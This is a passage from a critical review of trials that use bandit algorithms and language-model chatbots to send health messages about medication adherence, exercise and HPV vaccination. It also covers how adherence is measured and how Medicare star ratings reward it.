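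The researchers had written 128 texts by combining five ingredients: positive, negative or neutral framing, feedback on recent pill-taking, a mention of loved ones, a reminder or a piece of information, and a question to reflect on. Each day the algorithm chose which ingredients to use, and the system picked a matching text at random. The reward was the share of the day's doses the patient had taken, measured by bottle openings. Patients can open a bottle without taking a pill, though few have a reason to. This is a much better reward than app openings or replies because it is close to the behavior that matters and is available every day.

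Average adherence was 74.3% with the texts and 67.7% without them, a difference of 6.6 points. After adjustment for baseline differences, the gain was 13.6 points (confidence interval 1.7 to 27.1, p = 0.047). This result is fragile because adherence varied widely between patients. The standard deviation was about 30 points, while Lauffenburger and colleagues had planned for 12.5. With that much variation, two groups of this size given the same treatment would differ by 6.6 points or more about 40% of the time.

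Statistical significance therefore depends on the adjustment, which doubled the estimate. Adjusting was reasonable because the groups differed in education, marital status and number of diabetes drugs, which influence adherence. But in a trial of 60 people, the estimate can change a lot depending on which traits are adjusted for. The gain exceeded 30 points in patients with moderately high blood sugar and was not significant in the rest. An effect that large in about half of a small sample is more likely to be partly due to chance than to reliably show who benefits.

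Even if the 13.6 points are real, they measure the effect of getting a daily text compared with getting almost none. Patients in the control group received an introductory text and a reminder to reconnect their pill bottles if the bottles had been offline for a week. The intervention group received 5,143 texts, or about 177 per patient. A fixed daily reminder might have done just as well. Lauffenburger and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate the benefit of personalization, and say they left out a generic-text group partly to test the program's maximum efficacy. The trial's registry entry, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *reinforcement learning in diabetes mellitus trial*, had described a control group receiving untailored texts up to once a day.

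Lauffenburger and colleagues offer two signs that the algorithm learned. It often used negative framing at first, then shifted toward positive framing. The features of the texts also explained a growing share of the variation in daily adherence, over 40% by the end. But the algorithm used patients' characteristics to choose texts. If it sent some texts mostly to patients who reliably took their pills and others mostly to patients who didn't, the features would predict adherence better even if the texts had not become more effective. Such sorting would also undermine the trial's comparison of adherence after different types of text.

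The next step is a trial in which both groups get daily texts but the algorithm chooses them for only one group. *Digital interventions in medication adherence*, a 2025 review, found no study that had directly compared tailored with generic texts for adherence. Lauffenburger's team has now run such a trial, REINFORCE2 (NCT05742685), at Boston Medical Center. The control group gets untailored texts up to once a day, and the outcomes are pill-bottle adherence and blood sugar over six months. The registry record reproduced in Syfrah (2023) lists a completion date of December 17, 2025, and its March 2026 update shows no results.

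With only 28 patients, the trial is unlikely to settle whether personalized texts work better than generic ones. If adherence varies as much as it did in the first trial, two groups of 14 could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 32 points. Detecting a 5-point advantage would take roughly 570 patients in each group.

### DIAMANTE and its random-message group

The DIAMANTE trial included the comparison that REINFORCE lacked. Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, recruited people with diabetes and symptoms of depression from public clinics in San Francisco and through online advertisements. A quarter preferred Spanish. For 24 weeks, one group got a weekly text asking about their mood. A second group also got daily texts that the system picked at random. A third group got texts from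 the same collection, but a bandit using Thompson sampling chose the type of text and the time of day. Each day's texts could include feedback on steps, such as "Yesterday, you walked 3824 steps", and a motivational message. The bandit's reward was the person's step count, which an app read from their phone.

Aguilera and colleagues report that daily steps rose by 19% in the adaptive group over the 24 weeks, compared with 1.6% in the random group and 3.9% in the group with weekly mood texts. Percentages alone make this look like a clear win. The estimates behind them are less impressive:

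| | Bandit chooses | Random texts | Weekly mood text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily steps at the start | 3,197 | 3,698 | 3,480 |
| Change in daily steps per day of the trial | +3.6 | +0.35 | +0.8 |
| Daily steps at the end | 3,803 | 3,757 | 3,616 |
| Average over the 24 weeks | 3,500 | 3,727 | 3,548 |
| Days with no feedback text | 6.0% | 19.5% | Not applicable |
| Days with no motivational text | 9.3% | 24.3% | Not applicable |

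Aguilera and colleagues report the choices in the bottom two rows, and the other rows come from the straight lines they fitted to the step counts. By the end, the adaptive group walked about 46 steps a day more than the random group, which is less than a minute of walking. Averaged over the whole trial, it walked the least of the three groups. Its advantage is that it rose fastest, from the lowest start. On the first day it averaged 2,277 steps, about 1,200 fewer than the random group, and some of its rise may be a return to normal after an unluckily low start.

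The trial's statistical model probably also overstates how certain the rise is. It gave each person their own starting level but assumed that everyone in a group followed the same trend. People's activity drifts over six months because of injuries, new jobs and the weather. A model that ignores this drift treats thousands of days from 168 people as nearly independent evidence, so its confidence intervals are too narrow.

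The adaptive group also received more messages, because the bandit learned to rarely pick the "no message" option, which the random system picked often. Over 168 days, this works out to about 310 texts per person in the adaptive group, 18% more than the 262 in the random group. Aguilera and colleagues suggest that the bandit's texts were more relevant, but the difference in steps could come from the extra texts. A bandit can legitimately learn to send more, but a service could get the same benefit from a rule of always sending both texts. Comparing the bandit with that rule would show whether choosing the content helped.

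Aguilera and colleagues planned for 276 participants but recruited 195, largely because of the pandemic. After random assignment, they excluded 13 people who never installed the app or deleted it immediately, and 14 whose step data were missing or implausible. The main analysis required at least 28 days of step data because, they reasoned, the algorithm couldn't personalize without them. The trial therefore estimates the effect on people who stay, and if unwelcome messages drive some people away early, the results leave them out. The rule excluded only a few people here, but in a larger program with more dropouts it could hide a serious problem.

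The step counts are a proxy for walking. Participants got no instructions about carrying their phones, so a text that prompted someone to put the phone in a pocket would raise the count without any extra walking.

The results also differed by how participants were recruited. Among the 63 recruited from clinics, steps in the adaptive group rose by 31%, significantly faster than in the other groups. Among the 105 whom Aguilera and colleagues recruited online, steps in the adaptive group rose by 12%, and the trend did not differ significantly from the trend with random texts. The clinic patients had lower incomes and less access to such programs, so they may have had more to gain. A larger trial would be needed to test this, since there were only about 21 clinic patients per group.

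### A bandit against a language model

In all of these trials, an algorithm chose among messages that people had written in advance. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* reports a four-week field study from 2026 that compared this approach with a language model that writes each message. Of the 93 people who enrolled, mostly university students, 54 took part. Once a day they answered questions about their mood, stress and confidence in being active, and wrote a few sentences about their day. The app then used one of five methods, chosen at random, to produce a message about exercise, and the participant rated its helpfulness from 1 to 5.

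Each message used one of four behavior change techniques: gain framing, loss framing, social comparison, or a prompt to track one's own activity. The researchers used GPT-4 Turbo as the language model.

| Method | What picks the technique | What supplies the words | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random templates | Chance | Fixed template | 2.62 |
| Bandit with templates | Bandit | Fixed template | 2.76 |
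| Language model | Language model | Language model | 3.79 |
| Language model with past messages | Language model | Language model | 3.89 |
| Bandit with language model | Bandit | Language model | 3.79 |

The model's messages scored about one point higher than the templates on a five-point scale, which is a large gap. Adding the bandit made no detectable difference to either the templates or the model's messages.

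Some of the language model's advantage comes from using what participants had written about their day, which the templates did not do. In interviews, nine participants said they wanted a reply in proportion to what they had shared. One who had written at length and received a stock sentence complained, "I gave this whole message for like nothing." The model's messages were also noticeably longer than the templates. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity*, a companion paper on the same data, acknowledges that this may have raised the ratings regardless of content. A fairer test would compare the model with longer templates, or not ask people to write about their day if they will get a template in reply.

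The choice of technique may not matter much, but there are at least two other plausible explanations for the bandit's failure to help. The first is that the bandit had very little data to learn from. The bandit with templates received 191 ratings, an average of about 48 for each of the four techniques. Detecting a true difference of 0.3 points between two techniques would take roughly 270 ratings each.

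The second explanation is the bandit's formula, which the companion paper gives. It predicts a message's rating by adding a number that depends on the person's answers that day to one that depends on the technique. The first number is the same for all four techniques, so it doesn't affect how they compare. The bandit can therefore learn which technique is best on average, but not that loss framing suits one person and gain framing another. Personalization would require terms that combine the person's answers with the technique. The researchers added such terms in a later analysis and found no clear evidence that the best technique depended on the person, though with so few ratings they could easily have missed it.

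When the language model chose the technique, it used gain framing in 60% to 70% of its messages. The bandit spread its choices more evenly because Thompson sampling keeps trying options whose effects are still uncertain. Several interviewees liked the variety, and one said that people who could choose for themselves would stick to one type and never discover the others. Gain-framed messages had the highest average rating, 3.74, compared with 3.22 for self-tracking and 2.93 for loss framing. But the language model wrote a disproportionate share of them, and its messages scored well regardless of technique. Adjusting for the method reduced the advantage of gain framing over self-tracking from about 0.5 points to 0.2.

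The companion paper points out two practical advantages of combining a bandit with a language model. The prompts are shorter and so cost less, because the language model no longer has to choose among techniques, and the bandit chooses by an explicit rule that people can inspect.

The main limitation is that the bandit's reward was a rating of helpfulness, and people may rate a message highly without exercising more. The study's only measure of longer-term change was a questionnaire about motivation to exercise, which 28 participants completed both before and after. They reported feeling less guilty about not exercising and agreed slightly more that exercise is a waste of time. Neither change was statistically significant after correction for the number of questions, and participants completed the second questionnaire during final exams.

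## Trials of messages and conversations written by language models

Like *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility*, much of the research on model-written health messages measures only what people think of a message or what they plan to do. People often rate model-written messages above human-written ones, and a conversation with a model affects people's intentions about as much as a good leaflet does. Few trials have measured what people then did. The two most informative are both about vaccinating children against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes almost all cervical cancers, and their results seem to conflict.

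### Messages that people rated

In one of the first tests, Karinshak, Liu and colleagues had GPT-3, a model that predates ChatGPT, write short messages in favor of COVID vaccination. Raters found these more effective and better argued than comparable social media posts by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), according to *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025).

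Xia, Song and Zhu (2025), in *A comparison of the persuasiveness of human and ChatGPT generated pro-vaccine messages*, compared HPV vaccine messages written by GPT-4 with messages written by people. They started from 17 factors that young Chinese women consider when deciding about the vaccine, such as side effects, convenience and what other people do. For each factor, they gave GPT-4 a definition and asked for a persuasive message of at most 100 words. Sixty students rated how persuasive each message was on a single seven-point scale.

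GPT-4 scored higher on four of the 17 topics: side effects, misconceptions about vaccination, the example of admired groups, and conformity. The human writers scored higher on convenience, and the other 12 comparisons showed no significant difference. With 17 comparisons, about one should look significant by chance even if the writers are equally good, so the human lead on convenience (p = .036) may be due to chance. The evidence for GPT-4's leads is stronger, with p-values of .003 or less. If the human lead is real, it may be because GPT-4's style was too formal for a practical topic, as Xia and colleagues suspect, or because a useful message about convenience needs local facts, such as which clinic to visit, and the prompt supplied none.

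The model's clearest lead was on conformity, which the study defined as vaccination being "the choice of most people". Only about 10% of Chinese women aged 9 to 45 had received the HPV vaccine by 2022 (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*), so a message that followed the definition literally would probably have been false.

The exercise coach that Mantena and colleagues fine-tuned on expert messages also did well with raters. For general messages, 85% of people preferred the model's version, an even larger share than for messages matched to a person's readiness to change. Two behavioral scientists, who didn't know which messages came from the model, rated its messages 4.4 out of 5 on average for likely effectiveness and the experts' messages 2.8. But most of the raters were not the people who most need persuading. The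 researchers emailed 62,616 users of a heart-health app and got 1,004 responses. Of the 632 people in the final analysis, 318 were already exercising regularly and only 37 were not yet thinking about it. The two scientists' scores also deserve some skepticism, since behavioral scientists did poorly at ranking the CVS vaccination texts.

Chuan, Tang and colleagues (2026) went beyond ratings to measure attitudes in *Evaluating AI-Mediated Health Communication via Large Language Model–Based Frequently Asked Questions Rewriting*. They had GPT-4o write new answers of up to 50 words to the 11 most common questions on hospitals' web pages about clinical trials, then showed 440 Americans either the new answers or the originals. Attitudes toward joining a trial improved by 0.26 points on a seven-point scale with the new answers and by 0.13 points with the originals (p = .05). The gain seemed larger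 for older people, but only 21 participants were over 65.

The new answers were easier to read, at about a seventh-grade level instead of eleventh-grade. They were also much more cheerful, scoring 0.88 instead of 0.39 on a standard measure of tone that runs from −1 to +1, because the prompt had told GPT-4o to encourage participation by "providing positive evidence". The experiment can't separate the effect of clearer writing from that of a more favorable picture, which matters a lot when people are deciding whether to consent to an experiment.

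### How models compare with human persuaders

*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies that compared models directly with human persuaders. The studies had 17,422 participants and gave 12 separate results on politics, health and other topics. On average, models and people were about equally persuasive, with a difference of 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favor (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09).

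Hölbling and colleagues report an I² of 76%, which means that about three quarters of the variation between results came from real differences between the studies rather than chance. Language models clearly did better in some settings and worse in others. The researchers tested whether the model, the topic, or the format (a conversation or a single message) explained this variation, and none mattered significantly by itself. A formula combining all three explained 82% of the real variation, and it estimated that conversations did about half a standard deviation better than single messages. But the formula estimates six numbers from 12 results, so it would fit fairly well even if none of the factors mattered, as Hölbling and colleagues themselves warn.

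Only four of the 12 results concerned health, and two of those came from the GPT-3 vaccine study. All four came from tests of single messages that measured ratings, attitudes or intentions. Only one of the 12 results counted as behavior, and it came from a quiz. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the newest model tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the average is weak evidence about current models.

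A model that only matches human writers can still be useful to a health service, because its drafts cost almost nothing. But its effect would be about the same as that of the human-written messages that raised vaccination in the megastudies, which was one to three percentage points.

### Conversations scored as counseling

Some researchers judge a model by whether it follows a counseling method that already has evidence behind it, usually motivational interviewing. Raters can count the reflections in a transcript, where the counselor restates what the client said, and compare that with the number of questions. They can also measure the share of reflections that are complex, meaning they add something the client implied but didn't state. Higher values are a good sign on both measures. If a patient says "I keep forgetting my tablets, and honestly I feel fine without them," a simple reflection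 would be "You forget them a lot," and a complex one would be "You're not sure they're worth the trouble."

Shenoi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change*, built a coach named Aimi that uses a language model to write each reply in several steps. The model first classifies the stage of the conversation, from building trust to making a plan, and checks whether the client has gone off topic. It then chooses techniques that suit the stage, and finally writes the reply. Eighteen adults in Singapore chatted by text with Aimi, with a human coach who had recently trained in motivational interviewing, and with a scripted chatbot. An expert scored the transcripts.

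| | Aimi | Novice human coach | Scripted chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflections per question | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Reflections that were complex | 67% | 50% | 0% |
| Client talk about the behavior that favored change | 91% | 73% | 67% |

The last row looks closest to a real effect on people, but Shenoi and colleagues told the participants to play someone inactive, although 12 of the 18 met the guidelines for physical activity. Someone playing that role can express willingness to exercise without having to do any. The participants' own ratings of the three coaches did not differ significantly, and some found that Aimi was too long-winded and reflected too much.

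In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared models with real counselors, a harder test than Aimi's. They had GPT-4 rewrite 2,000 Chinese counseling dialogues in the style of motivational interviewing and fine-tuned three small open models on them. Two raters then scored 30 conversations with these models and 30 real counseling sessions, without knowing which was which. The models came close to the counselors in overall empathy and partnership scores, but they made fewer complex reflections and asked more questions per reflection. Aimi's advantage in complex reflections may therefore be partly due to the inexperience of the human it was compared with. Aimi also ran on a model several times larger than these.

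Neither study measured whether anyone changed a habit. Motivational interviewing works when trained people do it, and good scores show that a model can produce the right kinds of sentences, but clients might respond differently to those sentences when they come from software.

### What parents said they would do

The most careful trial that measured intentions is Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026), *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials*. They recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom whose children were old enough for the HPV vaccine but, as far as the parents knew, had not received it. They randomly assigned each parent to one of four groups. One group got no message, and another read their own government's material about the vaccine for at least three minutes. The other two groups chatted for three minutes with GPT-4o, which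 was instructed to encourage vaccination. For one of these groups, the chatbot wrote in its default style, with long answers and bullet points, and for the other it kept its replies short and conversational.

Afterwards, parents rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to vaccinate the child within a year. Sehgal and colleagues report the results as Cohen's d, the difference from the no-message group in standard deviations.

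| Group | Effect on intention right away (95% confidence interval) | Effect on intention at 45 days |
|---|---|---|
| Public health materials | 0.53 (0.36 to 0.70) | Modest gain |
| Default chatbot | 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65) | No gain |
| Conversational chatbot | 0.33 (0.17 to 0.49) | No gain |

Both chatbots and the written materials did better than no message at first, and the written materials did at least as well as either chatbot. Only the written materials still made a difference six weeks later. None of the three increased the share of parents who reported that their child had been vaccinated.

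The chatbots had a fair chance to outperform the written materials. Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026), an account from the team's own university, reports that parents spent more time with the chatbots. The three-minute minimum may even have made the written materials look more effective than they would be in practice, since few parents would choose to spend that long on a government web page. Sehgal acknowledges this and points out that a chatbot is at least more interactive. The trial can't show how many parents would open a link and keep reading, which a service that sends out links would need to know.

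The finding on vaccination is weaker than it looks. The trial had about 320 parents in each group, but reliably detecting even a doubling of the vaccination rate from 5% to 10% would take about 440 per group. Forty-five days is also a short time to arrange an appointment.

A larger trial, *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent*, found a similar result on intentions. Its 7,368 participants, recruited in October 2025, were Americans who had unvaccinated children or did not yet have children, and whose intention to vaccinate was below 75 out of 100. They talked with GPT-4 Turbo about the vaccine, read a CDC brochure, or talked with the model about something unrelated. Compared with the unrelated chat, the vaccine conversation raised intentions to vaccinate sons by 9.7 points and daughters by 7.7, while the brochure raised them by 8.0 and 5.5. The difference of about two points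 between the vaccine conversation and the brochure was not statistically significant for sons or daughters.

The researchers also noticed, after seeing the data, that the conversation produced more very large changes, of over 30 points. If that holds up, a chatbot might suit a minority of people with a specific worry that a brochure doesn't address. Testing this would take a new trial with the prediction written down in advance. Some of the intentions were also about children who hadn't been born yet, so they were far removed from an actual clinic visit.

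Sehgal and colleagues (2025) report that in an earlier HPV trial by Xu and colleagues, a conversation with GPT-4 Turbo raised parents' intentions to vaccinate by about four points more than a CDC brochure did. But parents only had to spend one minute on the brochure, while they spent an average of twelve minutes talking with the model. The extra time could explain the advantage.

*Informational briefing followed by LLM-guided motivational interview increases MMR vaccination intent* reports an online trial with 180 American parents who had doubts about the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. Half looked at four panels of information about the vaccine and then had a motivational interview with a language model. The other half got panels and a chat about car seat safety. Afterward, intention to vaccinate was about one point higher on a seven-point scale in the vaccine group (confidence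 interval 0.7 to 1.3). A later survey of 66 people found a similar gap.

One point out of seven is a large change, but the design cannot show that the interview caused it, because the vaccine group also got the information panels. In the two HPV trials, written information alone did as well as a chatbot. A third group that saw only the panels would have separated the effect of the interview from that of the panels.

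### Whether the answers are accurate and complete

A chatbot that writes its own replies can tell a parent something false without anyone noticing. In the personalized dialogue trial, the researchers had another model with web search check all 15,559 claims that GPT-4 Turbo made. It judged about 60 of them (0.4%) medically inaccurate. That rate is low, but the checking model may share some of GPT-4 Turbo's mistakes.

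A clinician found no errors in a random sample of replies from Sehgal and colleagues' chatbots, but the sample was drawn only from replies that another model had marked as rich in evidence. The clinician did not check vaguer replies or ones that relied on reassurance.

*Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots' Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information* tested how ChatGPT 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and a medical chatbot named Docus answered questions about the HPV vaccine. It found no false information or invented references, but some answers were inconsistent from one sentence to the next or left out information, and some links were broken or irrelevant.

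Omissions matter most when someone has told the model to persuade. Good patient information gives the size of the benefits and harms and says what remains uncertain. A persuasive message can leave out the harms even if every claim in it is true. For example, "Taking your tablets every day lowers your risk of a stroke" doesn't mention the dizziness that made the patient stop taking them. Checking each claim would not catch this, so a reviewer also needs a list of what each message has to include.

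### Vaccinations and bookings in China

Hou and colleagues ran the strongest trial so far in which a language model's conversations led to a recorded health behavior. They worked with ten middle schools in Shanghai and Anhui Province, where families pay for the HPV vaccine themselves. The domestic vaccine costs about $48 a dose. Most parents prefer the imported one, which covers nine types of the virus, but it costs $183 and often has a waiting list of six months or more.

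The researchers randomly assigned 180 school classes, half to a chatbot built on GPT-4 and half to usual care, meaning whatever HPV promotion was already going on locally. Parents in the chatbot classes could use it for two weeks, and coordinators sent them the link again every four days. When a parent asked a question, the system searched a database of material from Chinese health authorities that public health experts had checked, and GPT-4 answered from what it found. Parents could talk to an "expert" persona that gave references or a warmer "nurse" persona.

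| Two weeks later | Chatbot (1,294 parents) | Usual care (1,377 parents) |
|---|---|---|
| Daughter vaccinated, from official records | 17 (1.3%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Vaccination booked, from parents' reports | 75 (5.8%) | 24 (1.7%) |
| Vaccinated or booked | 92 (7.1%) | 25 (1.8%) |
| Consulted a health professional, from parents' reports | 49.1% | 17.6% |
| Willing to vaccinate, from parents' reports | 70.9% | 68.1% |

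Among parents given the chatbot, 7.1% had their daughter vaccinated or booked a vaccination, against 1.8% of the other parents, or about one extra vaccination or booking for every 19 parents. Four fifths of the chatbot group's 92 successes were bookings, which parents reported in a survey. Parents knew whether they had been given the chatbot, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Bookings can also fall through, especially when the wait is several months. The 17 vaccinations in the chatbot group, against 1 in the other group, are stronger evidence because they come from official records. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance unless the vaccinations were concentrated in a few classes. It is equivalent to about one extra vaccinated girl for every 80 parents.

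Of the 3,304 parents originally randomized, 633 are missing from the analysis, mostly because they dropped out or their answers could not be matched to the first survey. The losses were similar, with 309 in the chatbot group and 324 in the usual-care group. Even if none of the missing chatbot parents had vaccinated or booked, about 73 of the missing usual-care parents would have to have done so to close the gap between the groups. That is not plausible, so the losses cast more doubt on the size of the estimated effect than on its direction.

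Surprisingly, the two groups did not differ significantly in willingness to vaccinate, which was about 70% in both. Willingness was one of two main outcomes in the original plan, but the researchers made it a secondary outcome before formal enrollment began, after learning that they could get vaccination records. The chatbot seems to have led more parents to act without making them more willing, the reverse of what Sehgal and colleagues found right after their conversations. This was possible because many willing parents hadn't yet acted. Hou and colleagues' database included clinic locations and how to make an appointment, and parents often asked about cost, scheduling and availability.

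It is less clear that the conversations themselves caused the effect. Hou and colleagues could confirm from the chatbot's records that 1,051 of the 1,294 parents had a real exchange with it. Of those, 69 (6.6%) vaccinated or booked, compared with 23 (9.5%) of the other 243. The difference could be chance, and some of the 243 may have used the chatbot under other details or through a relative. Still, if the conversations caused the effect, the confirmed users should have had the higher rate. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the repeated links may explain part of the effect, since each one also reminded parents that the vaccine existed.

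They also report that parents who used the chatbot more than twice were about twice as likely to vaccinate or book, and that the nurse was "more effective" than the expert. But parents chose how often to log in and whom to talk to. A parent who has already decided to book has more reason to come back with questions, so these comparisons are confounded in the same way as the comparison of patients who did and didn't reply to the Nudge trial's texts.

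### Why the two HPV trials disagree

| | Sehgal and colleagues | Hou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parents | Online volunteers in three rich countries | Parents at ten Chinese schools |
| Comparison | No message, and official written materials | Usual care |
| Contact with the chatbot | One session of at least three minutes | Two weeks of access, with repeated links |
| Main outcome | Stated likelihood of vaccinating | Vaccination or booking |
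| Reported or recorded vaccinations | No increase at 45 days | 17 against 1 at two weeks |

Much of the disagreement comes from the trials' different comparison groups. Sharath Chandra Guntuku, the American trial's senior author, told Penn Engineering, "Comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test." His team's chatbots also did better than no message at first, and looked unimpressive only when compared with the written materials. The trial by Hou and colleagues had no group that received written materials, so it can't show whether a leaflet with the same facts and clinic details would have done as well.

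That doesn't explain why one trial found more vaccinations and the other didn't, because the American trial found no increase even compared with no message. Part of the reason is that the American trial was small. If the chatbot's true effect on completed vaccinations were the 1.2 percentage points seen in China, each American chatbot group would have had only about four extra vaccinated children. Detecting an effect that small would take roughly 700 parents per group even if almost no children in the control group were vaccinated, and more otherwise, so the American trial did not rule out the Chinese result.

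Length of use explains less than it seems to. The Chinese parents had access to the chatbot for two weeks, but the typical parent logged in once, and the median session lasted 2.9 minutes. They probably spent about as long talking to the chatbot as the American parents did. Unlike the American parents, they could open it when they had a question, and it could tell them where to go next.

Differences between the parents in the two trials may matter more. In the United States, about 60% of adolescents have had the HPV vaccine, so parents who haven't agreed to it have often turned it down or put it off. Penn Engineering describes the parents in the US trial as hesitant. In China, fewer than 5% of girls aged 9 to 14 had been vaccinated, and most of the parents in the trial there were willing. A message with practical help can get a willing parent to act, but a hesitant parent has to change their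 mind first.

A trial to determine whether conversations with a chatbot increase vaccination would need at least four groups: usual care, reminders alone, reminders with a written page, and reminders with a chatbot. The page and the chatbot would give the same facts and booking details, so any difference between those two groups would come from the conversation. The researchers would use official records to count vaccinations among everyone randomly assigned, including people who stopped answering surveys. They would follow participants for about a year so that people who booked had time to get vaccinated.

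Such a trial would need about 3,800 families per group to detect a difference between a chatbot that gets 12% of children vaccinated and a page that gets 10%. It would need closer to 10,000 if the researchers assigned whole classes, because families in the same class tend to behave alike. In Hou and colleagues' trial, this similarity was more than twice as strong as they had planned for.

A trial registered in 2025, *Effectiveness of Large Language Model-Based Chatbot Among Female University Students* (2025), comes close to this design. It includes university students and parents of junior high school girls, and it assigns people to a chatbot with science videos, the chatbot alone, the videos alone, or nothing. The Chinese school trial lacked a comparison between a chatbot and videos. The team behind that trial is already working to bring its chatbot to other countries, including Japan, according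 to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM).

Simulating the trial with language models would be much cheaper, but this doesn't yet work. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) tested the idea on two field experiments that had raised COVID vaccination in Ghana and Sweden, both with vaccinations checked in official records. The researchers tested models as released and models fine-tuned on related trials and surveys, on a pilot of the experiment itself, or on both. After training on the pilot, the models reproduced the vaccination rate in each group. Where the questionnaire had asked about attitudes, they could also predict who was likely to get vaccinated. But they did not reproduce the interventions' effects on behavior, and they made the estimates no more precise than a simple regression on four survey questions did. A model can learn from a pilot which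 people tend to get vaccinated, such as older people or those who trust doctors, without learning whom a message would persuade.

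## What adherence records and message logs can show

Trials are slow and expensive, and most health services will never run one. But a service that sends texts usually logs who got which message, and pharmacies and insurers record who refilled their prescriptions afterward. Linking these records would give a language model millions of examples to learn from at almost no cost. However, refill records only roughly show whether people take their medication, and the people who get a particular message usually differ from those who don't.

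### Measuring adherence

Researchers can't watch patients take their tablets at home, so they rely on substitutes.

| Measure | What it captures | How it errs |
|---|---|---|
| Refill records | Tablets collected | Collected tablets may sit in a drawer |
| Pill count | Tablets left at the next visit | Patients lose tablets or throw them away |
| Electronic bottle | The time of each opening | A lost connection can look like missed doses |
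| Self-report | What patients remember and will admit | People forget, or say what the doctor hopes to hear |
| Blood test | The drug or its effect in the body | It covers only recent doses |

*A meta-analysis of the association between adherence to drug therapy and mortality* (Simpson, Eurich and colleagues, 2006) pooled 21 studies, only two of which used blood tests to measure adherence. The studies also defined good adherence differently. One HIV study based it on whether patients had missed a dose in the past 48 hours, while another required refills covering at least 75% of the year. *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* (Hartz and He, 2013) analyzed two hormone trials from the Women's Health Initiative, a large American study of women past menopause. About 10% of the women had adherence above 100% by pill count, which means they had lost pills or taken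 extra ones.

Refill records seem more objective, but the result depends on the formula. Suppose the patient with high blood pressure collects 30 tablets on January 1, 30 more on February 10 and 30 more on March 22, and then stops. Her proportion of days covered for the year is 90/365, or 25%. Another common formula, the prescription-based medication possession ratio, leaves out the last batch and divides the rest by the days between the first and last pick-ups, which gives 60/80, or 75%. This ratio measures how regularly she took the drug before she quit, but leaves out the time afterward.

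In *Measuring medication adherence in patients with incident hypertension*, Tang, Quan and Rabi (2017) tried several adherence formulas on 2,199 older Canadians with newly diagnosed high blood pressure, counting patients as adherent if they scored 80% or more. With a fixed one-year window, the adherent share ranged from 24.1% to 90.5%, depending on how the formula handled people taking more than one drug. For example, a formula that adds up the days' supply of every drug gives a perfect score to someone who collects half the prescribed supply of each of two drugs.

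Tang and colleagues recommend the prescription-based ratio, partly because it had the strongest association with survival. That is a doubtful reason, because the ratio could predict survival just by identifying healthier people.

How adherence is calculated can change whether a drug seems to work. *Does the association between adherence to statin medications and mortality depend on measurement approach?* used two methods to analyze the same group of people taking statins, which lower cholesterol. When each person had one adherence figure for the whole follow-up, those with adherence of 80% or above died at about the same rate as the others (a ratio of 0.97). When the researchers let the figure change over time, the adherent patients' death rate was 25% lower.

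Electronic bottles have problems too. The REINFORCE trial had to turn away anyone who wanted to keep using a pillbox. Bottles may also change the behavior they measure, at least at first. Lauffenburger and colleagues checked for this by leaving out the first two weeks, and the result held.

### What insurers' ratings reward

Medicare, the American public insurance program mainly for people over 65, provides some of its coverage through private plans. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) rates those plans from one to five stars, and the ratings affect their bonus payments. CMS's *2026 Star Ratings Technical Notes* (2025) define three adherence measures, for diabetes drugs, statins and one family of blood-pressure drugs. A patient counts as adherent if filled prescriptions cover at least 80% of the days from the year's first fill until December 31, or until the patient dies or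 leaves the plan.

If a woman faints on her blood-pressure tablets and her doctor tells her to stop at the end of March, after three monthly fills, the adherence measure still counts the days through December. She scores 25%, and her health plan records a failure. She also fails if her doctor switches her to a calcium channel blocker, because the measure counts only certain families of blood-pressure drugs. The measure leaves out patients who are in hospice, on dialysis or taking one particular heart-failure drug, but not patients who stop because of side effects.

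The CMS measure of statin adherence has no exception for patients with muscle pain. A separate CMS measure tracks whether people with heart disease received a statin at all, and it excludes patients with muscle pain and older patients who are both frail and seriously ill. CMS is removing this second measure from the 2028 ratings, partly because it overlaps with the adherence measure, which will stay.

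CMS's *2027 Star Ratings Measures and Weights* gives each adherence measure three times the weight of the flu vaccination measure in a plan's rating. For blood-pressure drugs, a combined health and drug plan gets four stars when 91% of its patients pass and five stars at 93%. A texting program that moved two patients in every hundred over the 80% line could therefore raise a plan's rating on that measure by a star. The Pharmacy Quality Alliance, which developed the original adherence measure, reports that CMS is dropping 11 measures from the 2028 and 2029 ratings, which will give the remaining measures more relative weight (PQA, 2026). The industry group RISE advises plans to work out which measures "now carry disproportionate leverage".

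The 80% threshold also affects which patients a plan has reason to text. A patient who fills a prescription on January 1 can go 73 days without tablets that year and still pass. Once she misses a 74th day, she can't pass, so the plan gains nothing on this measure by helping her. A system that learned from this reward would concentrate on people near the threshold and neglect those furthest behind. According to PQA, CMS's expert panel suggested redesigning current measures, including medication adherence, to assess patient outcomes.

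### Good reasons to stop

Side effects are the most obvious reason to stop taking a medication. In the Women's Health Initiative trials, 66.5% of the women on hormones took more than 90% of their pills, compared with 72.0% of those on placebo. The women were assigned at random, so something about the hormones probably made some women less likely to take their pills. Hartz and He also found lower adherence among women with money problems, even though they got their pills through a trial. Cost probably matters more when people have to pay at a pharmacy.

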